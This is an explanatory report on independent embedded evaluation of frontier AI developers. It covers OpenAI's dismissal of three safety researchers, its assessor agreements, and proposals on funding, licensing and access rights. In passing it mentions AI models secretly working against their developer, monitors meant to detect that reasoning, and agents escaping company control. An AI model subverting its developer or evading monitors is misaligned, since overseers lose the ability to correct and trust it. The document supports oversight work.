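On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company and check whether it followed its stated safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

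On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia then signed the one-page White House accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It is also much vaguer than Altman's promise, since a short review by a consultancy of the company's choice might satisfy it. CNBC points out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

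In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would have employee-like access to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A harsh assessment could cost Accenture its evaluation fees and also make the tools it promotes harder to sell. Neither company's press release addressed this conflict, according to NPR. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

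Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot earlier in the year, and xAI has given METR access and computing credits.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently publicly expressed alarm about the direction of AI. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

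OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and its spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

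The researchers published an open letter and individual accounts on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

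OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI does not explain what the further breach was.

The public evidence isn't enough to settle the dispute. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on sensitive information while trying to help an evaluator. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make evaluators' work harder. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. Employees with that fear might answer an evaluator's questions but would be less likely to mention problems the evaluator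 hadn't asked about.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR within six weeks, though for less than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, specialise in how AI models work internally or behave when tested. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week over incidents in which the company had lost control of its agents. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord.

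| Assessor | Scope | Records and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; employees OpenAI has selected | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success; a second test of monitoring, agreed provisionally | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
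| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that researchers can spot and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

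Apollo's assessment has the clearest terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

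Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish this. If the logs are out of scope and OpenAI refuses to confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, but it also lets the company block evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

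METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, but the assessment does not cover misbehaviour in any other run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine also reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team.

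Goodfire's agreement, as described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), looks least like an audit and resembles contract work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but officials will learn only what Goodfire publishes about it.

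### Measured against "employee-like access"

Charnock and colleagues define Altman's phrase in practical terms. They propose that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. Evaluators should also get anything else they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares it. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

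Apollo's terms allow much less access than this, since the team can examine only agreed claims, models and periods and cannot speak freely with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might find a problem nobody had thought to mention. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

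OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

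OpenAI is right that there is no standard, but it knows what access its own safety researchers have. Although no employee sees everything at a company of its size, it would be unusual for one to need permission to talk to most colleagues.

Apollo's publication terms come much closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no comparable right in their summer test.

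### Changing who pays and who chooses the auditor

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluation. They urged developers to use evaluators that have full editorial control and that disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that several groups get the same access as a developer's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. These requests mainly concern access and publication, while other proposals address money first.

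Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Developers could then no longer withdraw an evaluator's fees, but they could still deny it access. In the earlier example, suppose that 16 of the 20 points of future value come from access and 4 from fees. With pooled funding, the loss an evaluator expects from publishing would fall from 4 points to 3.2, which is still more than the finding is worth. METR's experience also suggests that removing fees isn't enough, since it takes none and still feels the pressure. Someone would also have to divide the fund's money, and developers would have good reason to want a seat on that committee.

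California's expert panel suggested in November that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. An auditor's next job would then depend on a public agency rather than on the developer it had just criticised, and developers could not shop for a lenient auditor. The panel also proposed funding CalCompute, the public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, so it seems to expect developers to keep paying. Who pays matters less if developers cannot choose or dismiss the auditor.

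Having an agency assign auditors to companies would not settle which records the auditors may see. The agency would also need to know which of a few dozen organisations is competent to test a particular system. If it rotated auditors often, each new one would spend weeks learning how the company works. Auditors might start trying to please the agency, which could be a problem under a government that wants good relations with the industry.

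### Licences and rival evaluators

Licensing gives evaluators something to lose if they are too lenient. The California panel would let the state revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor is not independent or technically expert enough. Connecticut's pilot programme can select up to five verification organisations, Virginia has authorised a study of the idea, and a bill in Ohio would grant a voluntary licence only to organisations independent of the AI industry, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

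Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could depend on revenue from developers and "start rubber-stamping stuff". His organisation, Fathom, helped draft the federal bill that would license verifiers, so he has an interest in its adoption. Developers would still pay licensed verifiers and control their access, unless the licensing rules addressed this.

Social ties are harder for a licensing agency to regulate. A strict rule against past employment or friendships could disqualify many of the people who understand frontier models, while a loose one would change little. Compliance costs are also a heavier burden for small organisations such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A large consultancy can more easily afford a compliance department, but it is also more likely to have other business with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without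 sound institutional design could leave oversight open to capture.

Several evaluators with equal access could check one another. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the developer can publish whichever report it likes best, the chance that it has a report without the flaw is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If all three must publish, the chance that none of them reports the flaw is

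0.3³ ≈ 3%

An evaluator tempted to drop an awkward finding has to consider that a rival may publish it. But evaluators who share offices, methods and friends will tend to miss the same flaws, which would reduce the benefit of having several. A developer could also still deny them all access.

OpenAI's four agreements do not provide this kind of check, because each assessor examines something different on different terms. Giving several teams equal access would take more of the company's staff time and expose its secrets to more people. The Straits Times reports that AI companies already worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them on site, limiting what they can take away, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

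### Rights to enter, speak and disclose

Auditors need a developer's consent unless the law gives them a right of access. US law already provides for on-site inspections in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations of AI and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can now "almost dictate terms".

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment only serves to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. METR's pilot offers some evidence for this, since METR thanked company staff for putting substantial effort into helping it design the process. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, fears that voluntary tests may be a performance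 to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. A law could reduce both problems by setting a minimum of records and interviews that companies must provide while letting them offer more, though it would still have to protect trade secrets.

Employees also need protection if evaluators are to learn from them. The California panel recommends extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. That might not help in a dispute like Korbak's, because he says OpenAI dismissed him over conversations that were part of his job, and a law for people who report wrongdoing may not cover those. A narrower rule could bar retaliation against staff who answer an authorised evaluator's questions in good faith, but it would make some real leaks harder to punish.

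Charnock and colleagues also propose a way for evaluators to escalate serious concerns that the developer has not resolved. Evaluators would first go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body if that fails. A redacted finding could then still reach someone with the power to act on it.

The right to disclose the limits of an assessment is the easiest to grant. Developers can do so by contract without waiting for a law, as OpenAI now has for Apollo. This right leaves all four forms of dependence in place, but it lets officials give a report less weight or ask for the missing evidence, as Representative Casar did after METR listed what it had been unable to examine at OpenAI. However, a note about redactions covers only what the developer removed, so officials won't learn what an evaluator chose to leave out unless the evaluator tells them, as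 METR did in May.
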